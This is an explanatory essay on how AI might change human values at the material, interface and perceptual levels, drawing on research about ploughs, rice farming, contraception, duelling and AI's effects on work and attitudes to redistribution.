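# How AI systems may alter human values through the world, the interfaces and human perception

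## What counts as a change in human values, and where AI can act on it

Values are broad, lasting views of what matters, and they guide a person's choices in many situations, including work, family life and voting. They vary between people and over time, and technology is one cause of change. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) gives the example of contraception, which cut the yearly risk of an unwanted pregnancy from over 85 percent to under 5 percent and helped make sex outside marriage, once a source of shame, widely accepted. Artificial intelligence (AI) can similarly affect values by altering the conditions in which people live. It can also alter the information that reaches them and what they notice around them.

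Research on changes in human values studies what people value, not whether they are right to value it. Danaher and Sætra examine changes in what people believe to be good or obligatory and in how they act on those beliefs. They take no position on whether moral truth itself can vary. The essay *Why Values are Always Apt for Technological Disruption* (2024) likewise treats values as social facts, evident in what people say they value and how they behave.

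### Values, priorities, attitudes and judgements

Suppose a neighbour asks Marta to sign a petition against a shelter for homeless people at the end of their street. Marta cares a great deal about helping others and less about order and safety. These are her values, and she has ranked them this way for twenty years, in her friendships and in how she votes. Last week a burglar broke into the flat below hers, and this evening safety matters more to her than usual. Her value priorities have shifted for the moment, but their lasting order has not changed. She also dislikes the plan for the shelter, mainly because the council told nobody about it. This is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing. She then makes a single moral judgement, that signing would be wrong, because people would sleep outdoors all winter if the petition succeeded.

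Any of these can change without the others. A good leaflet might persuade Marta to support the plan without changing her values. An observer also can't infer her values from her decision, because several values bear on almost any act. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023) gives the example of churchgoing, which may express tradition, conformity, security and care for others while sacrificing pleasure, independence and excitement.

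A widely used survey by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart sorts people into "materialists" and "postmaterialists" by the goals they choose for their country. Schwartz cites work by Clarke and colleagues, who replaced the goal of fighting rising prices with creating more jobs and found that the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs version yields more materialists when unemployment is high, and the prices version yields more when inflation is high. The change in wording probably didn't change anyone's deeper values.

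Psychologists have also studied temporary priorities directly. In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues distinguish "value traits", which guide a person over time, from "value states", which guide a single act. They recorded the value states of 374 people across 13,873 everyday acts. Seligman and Katz had earlier proposed, as the review *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* describes, that people form a new order of priorities for each issue they face, even though their abstract ranking stays much the same. So an experiment that shifts what people say about one issue, as most chatbot experiments try to do, may leave their values unchanged.

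### Schwartz's circle and the portrait questionnaire

Schwartz derived ten basic values from three requirements of human life: bodily needs, coordination with other people, and the survival of groups. He arranged them in a circle, where neighbouring values have similar motives and opposite values tend to conflict. In order, they are self-direction (independent thought and action), universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (care for the people one knows), tradition and conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, and stimulation, which is next to self-direction. Stimulation and tradition are far apart because someone who chases novelty will probably undermine old customs. Achievement and power are neighbours because personal success tends to bring authority over others.

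Two broad oppositions summarise the circle. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposes self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), and openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz reports the same basic structure in samples from 67 countries. People differ in how they rank the ten values, which can be ordered in more than three million ways.

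To measure the ranking, Schwartz and his colleagues developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Its European version consists of 21 short descriptions of people, each of which suggests one value without naming it. One portrait for power begins, "It is important to him to be rich." Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Schwartz had them compare the portrait with themselves, rather than the reverse, so that they would focus on the few traits the portrait mentions. The questionnaire takes five or six minutes.

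Some people say that nearly every portrait is like them, while others say so of only a few, so researchers either control for each person's average answer or subtract it from every score. For example, on a scale where 6 means "very much like me", one respondent might average 5 across all the portraits and give security a 5, while another averages 3 and gives security 4.5. The first respondent has the higher raw score for security, but it only equals that person's average (5 − 5 = 0), whereas the second respondent's score is well above their own average (4.5 − 3 = 1.5).

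People may endorse values on such a questionnaire that they do not act on. Schwartz answers this concern with studies in which the ten values predict behaviour such as voting, consumer purchases and the choice of a university subject. The questionnaire still measures individuals' values only roughly. When Israeli students filled in both the portraits and Schwartz's older, longer survey, their two scores correlated at 0.67 for security but only 0.44 for conformity.

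### How much adults change

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020 and measured nine of Schwartz's values seven times. They compared each person's ranking of the values in 2008 and 2020, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.61, with Baby-boomers the most stable at 0.64 and Millennials the least at 0.48. They also checked whether people who rated a value higher than other people did in 2008 still did so in 2020, and this correlation averaged 0.44.

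This correlation probably makes the change in people's values look larger than it was. The same correlation was only 0.53 between 2008 and 2009, and few people overhaul their values in a year. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation probably comes from imprecise measurement and passing moods. Extending the interval by eleven years lowered the correlation by only another 0.09.

Young adults' values change more, but change continues after 25. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels, which survey the same people repeatedly. One covered 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers over 18 years, and the other covered 19,566 members of the general population over 26 years. Values kept developing until about the age of 40, though more slowly than in youth. Self-transcendence and conservation became more important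 with age, while self-enhancement became less important. Long studies of this kind are rare, and these two come from neighbouring rich countries. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* also found that a value is much more stable when the person rates it as highly important.

For attitudes and behaviour, as opposed to values in Schwartz's sense, the best evidence comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two models of how a person's answer *y* at time *t* comes about:

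active updating: *y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *v*(*t*)

settled dispositions: *y*(*t*) = *U* + *v*(*t*)

Here *v* is whatever influences the person at the time, and *U* is a fixed personal baseline. In the active updating model, an influence carries over into every later answer, while in the settled dispositions model it is gone by the next interview. Three interviews are enough to tell the models apart. Under active updating, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does, whereas under settled dispositions both should predict it equally well.

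Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 survey items from 2006 to 2014. About 40 percent showed no sign of active updating, and on most items less than 1 percent of the sample made a lasting change. When asked whether a woman pregnant after rape should be able to get a legal abortion, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of those changes were temporary or mistaken, about half of these people, or 129, would give the new answer again in the third interview. 147 did, and the additional 18 or so seem to have changed their minds for good. The items with the most lasting change included confidence in banks and people's expectations of finding a good job, during a period that included the Great Recession.

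The method cannot detect an influence that pushes all respondents the same way, because the model's constant term absorbs it. This matters for technologies that reach nearly everyone. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) partly addresses the problem. It analysed the same items separately in each of three panels, which made 536 cases. Settled dispositions fitted best in 71 percent of cases and active updating in 16 percent, while the rest were unclear. A stricter model, in which even the average answer stays constant over the four years of a panel, still fitted 83 percent of cases acceptably.

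Yet public opinion does change over longer periods. In 1972 more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and three decades later the view was so rare that the survey dropped the question. If adults seldom change their views for good, much of this kind of change must come from younger people with different views replacing older people who die. Kiley and Vaisey interpret their results as broad support for this explanation, though the results do not show what percentage of the change comes from generational replacement. Exceptions include some questions about gay rights, on which adults do appear to have changed their minds.

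*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) disputes how far the argument goes, objecting that short panels miss the lasting changes that follow major life transitions, for which longer panels provide growing evidence. Part of the disagreement may be over whether to ask if people change or how much they change. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* measured how much, using 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, and found that change within a person is common but generally small.

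### Trends that turn back, and how to describe them

Public attitudes that have moved in one direction for years can reverse. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) reproduces General Social Survey figures in which the share of Americans who called same-sex relations "not wrong at all" rose from 11 percent in 1973 to 13 percent in 1990, 29 percent in 2000, 42 percent in 2010 and 62 percent in 2021. But the paper also cites research that found support for LGBTQ+ rights falling on several measures after years of steady increase, most sharply among Republicans and young people. The most recent General Social Survey figures may not be fully comparable with earlier ones, because the survey gave up purely face-to-face interviews in 2021 and has since relied mainly on web questionnaires, where people may answer sensitive questions more frankly.

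Priorities among values can also shift back, and faster. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) cites research suggesting that health and safety gained importance relative to privacy, democracy and economic welfare early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and that part of this shift reversed later in the pandemic.

A convenient measure of the speed of such changes is half-time, the time in which half of an eventual change has taken place. If a change slows down steadily as it nears its end, the distance still to go halves with every half-time *h*:

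*V*(*t*) = *V*(end) − [*V*(end) − *V*(start)] × (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

With a half-time of five years, support that starts at 20 percent and is heading for 60 reaches 40 percent after five years, 50 after ten and 55 after fifteen. Real trends are less regular, but they still have a midpoint, and the time taken to reach it depends on the start and end points chosen. If the trend on same-sex relations were to end at 62 percent, the midpoint counting from 1973 would be 36.5 percent. The figures passed that level around 2006, which gives a half-time of about 33 years. Counting from 1990, before the steep part of the rise, gives 16 or 17 years. Calculating the half-time of a change that is still under way requires guessing where it will end.

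Whether a change is reversible depends on three things that don't always go together: whether values return when the influence stops, whether anyone can restore the earlier conditions, and whether the people who changed would want that. The pandemic shift partly reversed. The change brought by mobile phones is harder to reverse, because they removed the excuse of being out of reach, and a person who gives up her phone may find that others still expect her to answer. A government could in principle ban contraception, but most people who have come to accept sex before marriage would presumably not want the shame to return.

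A change shows hysteresis when removing its cause does not undo it. The word comes from physics, where a piece of iron can stay magnetic after the magnet is taken away. Kiley and Vaisey's two models differ on this point. In the settled dispositions model, a person drifts back to their baseline, while in the active updating model, the person stays changed until something else comes along. Young people who form their dispositions under new conditions have no earlier baseline to return to, so a change that spreads through them takes decades to arrive and may be very hard to reverse. The extreme case is lock-in, in which values or institutions cannot change for a very long time.

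### Three levels at which AI can act

AI could affect Marta's values at three levels. The material level covers conditions of life such as work, scarcity, relationships, buildings and institutions. If software takes over Marta's bookkeeping job, she may have to worry about the rent for the first time, and after some years security may matter more to her than it used to. The interface level is the information that a feed, search tool or AI assistant selects, orders or writes for a person. If Marta asks an assistant to summarise the dispute over the shelter, the summary might open with crime figures and mention the homeless people only in the last line. The perceptual level covers what a person can sense, what they notice and how they interpret it. A doorbell camera that recognises faces could alert Marta whenever a stranger stops near the house, until she starts to see passers-by as possible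 intruders.

The boundaries between the levels are not sharp. A doorbell alert gives Marta information, but it also affects how she sees the street afterwards, when her phone is in her pocket. Still, the levels tend to differ in what they change first. A slanted summary may change only her attitude to one shelter, whereas years of insecure income could reorder her values.

Danaher and Sætra offer a finer division that covers all technology. Their six mechanisms concern how people make decisions, relate to one another and perceive situations. The table places each mechanism at the level where it mainly works.

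| Mechanism | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Changes people's options | Mechanical ventilation can sustain a body after brain death, which raised new questions about organ donation and led to a new definition of death | Material |
| Changes the costs of a decision | Contraception lowered the risks of sex outside marriage; feeds that confirm people's biases make the truth harder to reach | Material for contraception, interface for feeds |
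| Makes new relationships possible | People befriend distant strangers online, or form attachments to robots | Material |
| Changes burdens and expectations within relationships | Constant access to email creates a duty to reply promptly | Material |
| Changes the balance of power within relationships | Cameras help governments to watch citizens, and citizens to record police brutality | Material |
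| Changes moral perception | Ultrasound images present the foetus as a separate being and a possible patient | Perceptual; interface where software selects or words the information |

Danaher and Sætra show that a single device, the smartphone, can set all six mechanisms in motion. They illustrate the mechanisms with cases and make no claim about which matters most, so the list describes what might happen but not how often. It also leans towards the material level. Washing machines fit into it easily, while software that writes a different message for every reader has no category of its own and is split between costs and perception.

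### When existing values do not settle a situation

Van de Poel and Kudina draw on the American philosopher John Dewey to explain why a new option or a new image would lead to a new value. They treat values as tools for judging situations, which people carry over from earlier experience and to some extent share. These tools usually work, but sometimes a technology creates what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong but cannot yet say what the problem is. Their immediate reaction conflicts with their existing values, and this prompts them to think and try out solutions.

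Van de Poel and Kudina explain the possible results with a story. Jane is very hungry and has four slices of bread to share with her brother Bob. She wants all four, but she also believes in fairness, and on reflection she decides that three for her and one for him is fair, because she is hungrier. If this new reading of fairness applies only to that lunch, van de Poel and Kudina call it value dynamism. If Jane and many other people repeatedly reach the same conclusion, until fairness generally comes to mean "according to need", the result is value adaptation. The third possibility is value emergence, in which a society with no idea of fairness might invent one after repeated quarrels over food. Sometimes the values and their meanings stay the same and only their relative importance changes, as in the pandemic.

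Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera that Google introduced in 2013, illustrates this process. Google understood privacy as wearers' control over their own data. This did not help people nearby, who could not tell whether the glasses were filming them in a restaurant or a locker room. They began to describe privacy in other ways, such as the courtesy of leaving strangers alone. This change was value dynamism where the new ideas applied only to Glass, and adaptation where they entered the wider debate about digital technology. Sustainability is an example of emergence. The term dates from German forestry in 1713, but sustainability became a worldwide concern only in the late twentieth century, as environmental damage mounted and people could not address it with existing ideas of progress and efficiency.

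This account is in slight tension with the panel data. Dewey was a pragmatist, and Kiley and Vaisey trace the active updating model, which fitted their American respondents worse, to pragmatism. The account and the data are compatible if indeterminate situations are uncommon. Vaisey and Kiley say that settled attitudes can change durably when circumstances change, but that such circumstances seem to be rare and mostly confined to major public events. If AI made indeterminate situations frequent, the low rates of change from 2006 to 2014 would be a poor guide to future rates.

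Van de Poel and Kudina's explanation works less well for value drift, the gradual change in values that nobody chose as a whole, because the explanation begins with unease. If a feed shifts a person's priorities slightly every week, the person may never feel that anything is wrong, and so would have no reason to start the thinking that Dewey described.

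## How earlier technologies changed values by changing how people live

AI is too recent to show how a technology changes values over several generations. Ploughs, rice paddies and coal have been in use for long enough, and economists, psychologists and historians have studied the people who lived with them. Most of these studies compare societies that differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to establish that the technology caused the differences in values.

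### How a farm tool can become a norm

In the usual explanation, a technology makes something possible, cheap or scarce. People then adjust their habits and institutions, children grow up with the new arrangements, and norms form that may outlast the technology.

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup applied this reasoning to the plough. Where people farm with hoes and digging sticks, women can do much of the work. A plough takes upper-body strength, a firm grip and bursts of power, either to pull it or to control the animal that does. Ploughing also reduces the need for weeding, which was usually a job for women and children. And it is hard to combine with childcare, because a mother can't leave an ox as easily as she can put down a hoe when her child cries. So men took over the fields, women worked at home, and their children came to think this was natural. Later generations applied the same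 belief to work that doesn't need much strength, such as running a business or sitting in parliament.

Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, explain why such a belief might survive the move from farms to offices. They regard it as a rule of thumb. People rely on general ideas of what is proper because working out the best course in every situation takes time and information, and they seldom check whether the original reason still holds. Laws can also sustain the belief, for example by giving women weaker property rights. The economy can do the same if a society that expects women to stay at home specialises in heavy industries that offer them few jobs. Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, add the example of dowry. In plough societies the bride's parents tend to pay the groom's family, which makes daughters expensive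 and encourages parents to invest more in their sons.

### The plough and women's work

To test Boserup's idea, Alesina and colleagues used the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of 1,265 ethnic groups as they lived before industrialisation. Of the 1,156 groups with data on plough use, 159 used the plough. The researchers matched 7,612 present-day languages to groups in the Atlas and combined the matches with population maps to estimate how many people in each country descend from plough users. They then compared countries with similar incomes, climates and political histories.

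In pre-industrial societies that used the plough, women did much less of the farming than in those that didn't. The difference was 0.88 points on a five-point scale from "males only" to "females only". The pattern continues today. In a country where everybody's ancestors used the plough, the share of women who are in the labour force is 12 percentage points lower than in a similar country where nobody's did (the average is 51 percent). The share of firms with a woman among the main owners is 15 points lower, and women's share of seats in parliament is about 5 points lower.

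These figures describe behaviour. To measure attitudes, Alesina and colleagues used a World Values Survey question on whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Agreement ranges from 3.6 percent in Iceland to 99.6 percent in Egypt. People in districts where everyone has plough-using ancestors are 19 percentage points more likely to agree than people in districts where no one does. Between districts of the same country, the gap shrinks to 10 points and is only weakly significant. This single question about employment does not measure broader values.

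The link between plough use and women's employment also weakens within countries, and it disappears in the World Values Survey. Alesina and colleagues suspect that a person's district is a poor guide to their ancestry, so they used census data on ethnicity from eight countries. Women from plough-using groups were on average 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force, though Mongolia and the Philippines showed no clear difference. Most food in Mongolia came from herding, so the plough mattered less there, but the researchers have no explanation for the Philippines.

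### Whether the plough was the cause

Societies that already kept women at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough. Alesina and colleagues address this with instrumental variables, a method that uses something that influenced plough use but that people's beliefs could not have influenced. They used the crops that the ancestral land could support. Wheat, barley and rye need large areas of soil prepared quickly, so a plough helps a great deal. Sorghum and millet can grow on thin, sloping or rocky ground, where a plough helps less. Which of these crops will grow depends on soil and climate, not on the inhabitants' beliefs about women.

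People whose ancestors lived on land suited to wheat, barley and rye have less equal gender roles today. Using land suitability to estimate the plough's effect raises the estimated reduction in women's employment from 12 percentage points to 22. Alesina and colleagues suggest that simply comparing people by whether their ancestors used the plough understates the effect, because advanced societies were more likely to adopt the plough and are also richer now, with more women in paid work.

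The method only works if crops affected gender roles through the plough alone, and the paper's figures cast doubt on this for employment. Ancestral land suited to sorghum and millet is associated with a female labour force participation rate about 19 percentage points higher, yet it hardly predicts whether people used a plough. Something else about those crops, or the places where they grow, seems to affect women's employment. The results for firm ownership and parliament do not have this problem, so the case for a causal effect is stronger for them than for the headline result on employment.

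Religion is another possible cause. When Alesina and colleagues control for the shares of Catholics, Protestants, other Christians, Muslims and Hindus in each country, the effect on employment falls by a fifth, from 12.4 points to 9.9. But the plough may have had some of its effect through religion. Boserup linked plough farming to the seclusion and veiling of women, and the historian Fernand Braudel wrote that male gods and priests displaced mother goddesses in Mesopotamia as the plough spread there. If they are right, controlling for religion removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure.

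### Rice, wheat and two state farms

The psychologist Thomas Talhelm similarly argues that, over time, growing rice made cultures more collectivistic than growing wheat did. By collectivism he means close ties and strong duties within trusted relationships, which can coexist with coldness to strangers. Traditional paddy rice took about twice as many hours of labour as wheat, according to *Relationship between rice farming and polygenic scores potentially linked to agriculture*, and neighbours often had to share irrigation systems. In Vermont Public's *Rice Theory* (2014), Talhelm explains that families had to flood and drain their fields at the same time, and that a farmer who flooded too early would anger the neighbours. The village also had to pay for the canals together.

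In 2014 Talhelm and colleagues reported such differences between China's rice-growing south and wheat-growing north, but the two regions also differ in climate and history, and their populations have some genetic differences. *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* (Talhelm and Dong, 2024) makes a better comparison, between two state farms that the government founded in the northern province of Ningxia in the mid-1950s. The farms are 56 kilometres apart and have almost the same temperature and rainfall. Lianhu grows rice, while Qukou grows wheat because most of its land is 50 to 100 metres above the Yellow River, which makes irrigation too expensive.

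The settlers did not choose their farm, and the government seems to have assigned them without considering their experience. In 1960 it sent nearly equal numbers of young people from Zhejiang, a rice province, to each farm. Of the 234 farmers whom Talhelm and Dong tested in 2017, only one was born in a province that mainly grows rice. Hardly anyone had farmed either site before, and the same organisation ran both farms, so local tradition and government policy are unlikely to explain the results.

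The farmers did three tasks. They drew circles to represent themselves and their relatives, and the researchers measured how much larger they drew their own circle. They imagined business deals with an honest or dishonest friend or stranger, and could pay to reward or punish the other person. Finally, they chose which of two pictures belonged with a third, such as whether a rabbit belonged with a carrot, which shows thinking in relationships, or with a cat, which shows thinking in categories.

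Rice farmers drew themselves smaller, favoured friends over strangers more strongly, and chose more pairs based on relationships. The differences were statistically significant but small, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.18. Most of the extra loyalty to friends came from punishing dishonest strangers more harshly. The tasks measure self-image, choices in imagined deals and habits of thought rather than values themselves.

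The difference in thought style appears only after adjusting for age, mothers' education and other characteristics, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. A more serious weakness is that the study has only one farm of each kind. Testing more farmers would make the difference between Lianhu and Qukou more certain, but it could not show that rice caused the difference rather than an early manager or some other accident of one farm's history. That would require several pairs of farms. Still, the study makes climate, selective migration and genes much less plausible as explanations, and its results agree with those of the comparison of north and south.

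### Energy and the values of whole eras

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris makes a much larger claim in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He begins with a memory from Assiros, a Greek farming village where he joined an excavation in 1982. An old man rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. A student asked why she wasn't riding, and the man replied that she didn't have a donkey. Morris wanted to explain why this answer seemed obvious to the old man and shocking to the students.

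His explanation is that the way a society gets its energy determines how it can organise itself, and that each form of organisation rewards different values. Foragers, who live from wild plants and animals, mostly favour equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers favour hierarchy and tolerate less violence. People in societies that burn coal, oil and gas favour most kinds of equality and tolerate very little violence. The mechanism is a kind of selection, in which people in a forager band do better if they value equality but are ready to settle problems violently, according to the Commonwealth Club's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), an announcement of a talk by Morris. On this view, the old man had a farmer's values and the students had those of the fossil-fuel age.

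Morris sums up the theory as "each age gets the thought it needs". *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, an otherwise admiring review in The Humanist, calls this a tautology. The objection is fair if the only evidence that an age needed certain values is that people held them. It fails to the extent that the theory makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. For example, Morris examines only violence and a few kinds of hierarchy, but says critics could refute him by showing that other values do not follow the same pattern.

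The book includes replies from four critics. The classicist Richard Seaford objects that Morris assumes competition and efficiency drive all cultural change, and so presents the ideology of modern capitalism as a law of nature (Pitetti, 2017, *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*). Morris dismisses this objection. The historian Jonathan Spence writes about the limits of measuring historical values. This is a serious problem for a theory that covers 20,000 years, because there are no surveys of what ancient foragers valued. Morris also has only three broad stages to compare, and much besides the energy supply changed between them.

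The research on ploughs and rice raises another problem for Morris. Hoe farmers and plough farmers both live from domesticated plants, yet their descendants differ over the role of women, and rice and wheat farmers appear to differ in how they treat friends and strangers. Morris could reply that he describes only broad tendencies, but then the source of energy leaves a lot unexplained, including some of the gender hierarchy that the story of the donkey was meant to account for.

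Morris's language comes close to technological determinism, the view that a society's technology determines its culture. Hopster and colleagues explicitly reject this view, and the plough data support them, showing that a technology can make a norm more likely without making it inevitable. Adding ancestral plough use to the other factors in the cross-country comparison raises the explained share of variation in women's employment only from 34 to 40 percent.

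### Technologies that set off or speed up moral change

Hopster and colleagues describe duelling in Britain as one case in which technology unsettled an existing norm. Gentlemen regarded duelling as a way to defend their honour. Until the eighteenth century they mostly fought with swords, which few people outside the aristocracy owned or could use. Pistols needed less training. Hopster and colleagues suggest that this let businessmen and tradesmen take part, after which duelling no longer marked a man as a gentleman and came to look vulgar or ridiculous. It had died out by the mid-nineteenth century.

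Pistols also made duels less deadly at first, because they were inaccurate and because someone usually had to fetch them, which gave the duellists time to calm down. When more accurate guns appeared, duellists discouraged sights and rifled barrels and stood further apart. So their norms also shaped how they used the technology.

Hopster and colleagues take many of these details from the historian Robert Shoemaker, but he disagrees with their conclusion. In his London records, the share of duellists who were not gentlemen grew somewhat, but the great majority were still gentlemen. He thinks duelling declined because people began to expect gentlemen to be gentle and self-controlled, and because the courts and newspapers offered other ways to defend a reputation. Pistols may have contributed to the change, but the evidence that they started it is weak.

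The evidence that contraception changed values is stronger, though values also influenced the technology. The number of people using contraceptives worldwide rose from about 30 million in the early 1960s to about 900 million in the mid-1990s. In the United States, the share of people who saw nothing wrong with sex before marriage rose from 29 percent in the early 1970s to 55 percent in the 2010s. But sexual norms among the young had already loosened in the 1920s. The campaigner Margaret Sanger had founded the American Birth Control League in 1921, and in the 1950s her organisation and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick paid for research that led to the pill. The pill gave people who already wanted more sexual freedom a reliable way to have it, and probably changed other people's views by removing much of the risk of pregnancy.

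Meat may become a similar case. Many people in Western countries now object to the suffering of farm animals, but meat production in Europe and North America has grown since the 1960s. Technology has contributed to both trends. Antibiotics and vaccines made factory farming possible and helped move animals out of sight, while activists with cameras have brought their treatment back into view. Hopster and colleagues cite the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argues that moral criticism of an institution gains force once there is a workable alternative, as wage labour was to slavery. If meat grown from cells became cheap and tasted good, people who already feel uneasy about factory farms could act on their unease without giving up much. Others might consider for the first time whether factory farming is wrong, because they would no longer need to justify what they eat.

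### How fast the changes came

The sources allow only rough estimates of speed, and the outcomes are so different that the estimates are not directly comparable.

| Case | What changed | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| Plough | Women's work and attitudes towards it | Unknown, because the Ethnographic Atlas gives no adoption dates for most plough-using groups |
| Rice on a state farm | Self-image, treatment of friends and strangers, style of thought | Measurable after about 60 years |
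| Fossil fuels | Majority views on hierarchy and violence, according to Morris | About two centuries, after some 10,000 years of farming values |
| Duelling with pistols | The link between duelling and honour | Roughly 50 to 100 years from the spread of pistols to the end of duelling |
| Contraception | Attitudes to sex before marriage in the United States | A half-time of at most about 40 years, if the change began in the early 1970s and ended at 55 percent |
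| Alternatives to meat | Attitudes to farm animals, with little effect on diets so far | Still under way |

For rice it is possible to go a little further. The difference in thought style between the two farms was 28 percent of the difference that earlier research had found between northern and southern China. Suppose that the farms are slowly moving towards the full difference, at a steadily slowing pace. With 28 percent of the change complete after 62 years, the half-time *h* follows from

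(1/2)^(62/*h*) = 0.72

which gives about 130 years. This could be far too long. Southern China also has family clans and other institutions that strengthen the effect of rice, and the state farm lacks them. If it never develops them, the change there may already be complete, with a half-time of less than a lifetime.

### What remained after the cause had gone

The best evidence on persistence comes from people whose families emigrated. Alesina and colleagues studied women born in the United States to immigrant parents, who faced the same laws and labour markets whatever their background. Women whose parents came from countries with a full history of plough use were 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than those whose parents came from countries with none, a gap 35 to 50 percent as large as the one between the countries themselves. Among children of immigrants in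 Europe, the gap in attitudes to whether men should have priority when jobs are scarce was a similar fraction of the gap between countries, though it falls by about half without an adjustment for income in the parents' country.

So the gap was smaller by half or more in the first generation born abroad. Some of that reduction may be due to who emigrated, since emigrants are not typical of the countries they leave. The part of the gap that remained, although no one in these families needed to plough, probably reflects beliefs that parents passed on, perhaps with help from neighbours of the same origin. This is partial hysteresis, in which a new environment seems to undo much of the effect but a substantial part remains.

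The rice farm offers a weaker test. Managers have moved about a third of the farmers to dry crops each year since 2000 because irrigation water is short. Talhelm and Dong found that farmers who had grown little or no rice that year were just as collectivistic as the others. But one year is a short time, and these farmers still lived among rice growers and expected to return to the paddies. Stronger evidence comes from earlier studies that found similar differences among university students and among Starbucks customers in large Chinese cities, most of whom have presumably never planted rice.

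It is harder to tell from the other cases whether values would revert, because the technology is still in use. Duelling did not return, but the aristocratic society that had supported it did not return either. Nobody knows whether people would go back to earlier attitudes to sex before marriage if contraceptives disappeared, or to earlier attitudes to hierarchy if fossil fuels ran out. Morris expects people to abandon some of their present values once they get energy in another way.

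Even a very old norm can weaken quickly when conditions change. In the north-eastern United States in the early nineteenth century, women did little farm work because it paid them poorly, so they were available when factories opened. Americans descend largely from plough-using societies, yet the share of women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25 percent in 1950 to 46 percent in 1970.

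## How AI changes work, relationships and dependence, and what that may do to values

Ploughs and factories changed values by changing who did which work and who depended on whom. AI could do the same in four ways. Paid work may stop being people's main source of income and status. Things that used to be scarce, such as expert advice, may become so cheap that people care less about them. AI companions may change what people expect of one another. And governments and companies that no longer need people's labour or consent may stop responding to what people value. Researchers have only begun to test these ideas, and have mostly measured attitudes, religious belief or wellbeing rather than values in the broad sense.

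### Paid work, income and standing

A job gives most adults an income and often the respect of other people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note that payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of the American economy for over a century. If AI did most of the work, people would have to get money and respect elsewhere. Even someone with a secure income might come to care less about achievement without an employer or colleagues to reward it.

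So far, most people seem to want to keep working. In *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the Collective Intelligence Project's survey of frequent AI users, 40 percent expected their own jobs to be automated within a decade, yet respondents preferred work to a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that Americans likewise prefer a jobs guarantee. These are attitudes to policies among people who mostly live in a wage economy, so they are weak evidence of what people would value after a generation without jobs.

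There is conflicting evidence on how exposure to AI at work relates to support for redistribution, the use of taxes and benefits to move money from richer to poorer people. Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, found that Western Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI support redistribution less. They are also less likely to favour the left or the populist right, and more likely to favour the mainstream right. Lall attributes this to workers expecting AI to make them more productive and raise their pay. But people choose their occupations, so those in exposed ones may already have held these views.

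In a British experiment with contrasting results, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024, *Rage Against the Machine?*) gave 1,041 adults three office tasks in July 2023, such as improving an email about a dispute at work, and encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT. Using it did not make people more afraid for their own jobs, and it improved their opinion of AI, but they also supported more progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left. A later version of the paper describes the policy result more narrowly, as stronger support for measures such as retraining. The researchers suspect that participants expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about other people, though they had not registered this explanation in advance.

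The two results may be compatible, because half an hour with a new tool is very different from years in an occupation. Opinions on the subject also shift easily. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and showed some of them a short fictional political statement. A pessimistic statement about AI and automation raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But both statements, and a balanced one, slightly raised support for redistribution, so thinking about the subject may itself have had an effect. Battiston and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Anelli and others showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. The videos changed support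 for restrictive policies such as a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

*Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, an experiment in Japan due to run until March 2027, may provide better evidence. It will test whether people's beliefs about their exposure to AI affect how much redistribution they want. Even a clear result would concern an attitude and would not by itself show which value had changed, if any, because one person may support higher benefits out of care for others and another out of fear for their own income.

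### Whether free time would bring out values people already hold

A world with less necessary work might let people act on the values they already have more than it changes those values. Marta, the bookkeeper who cares a great deal about helping others, spends most of her week on other people's accounts. If software did the accounts and she still had a secure income, she could spend her days working with homeless people. Her behaviour would change a great deal, though her values would hardly change. Contraception partly worked this way, by letting people who already wanted more sexual freedom act on that wish.

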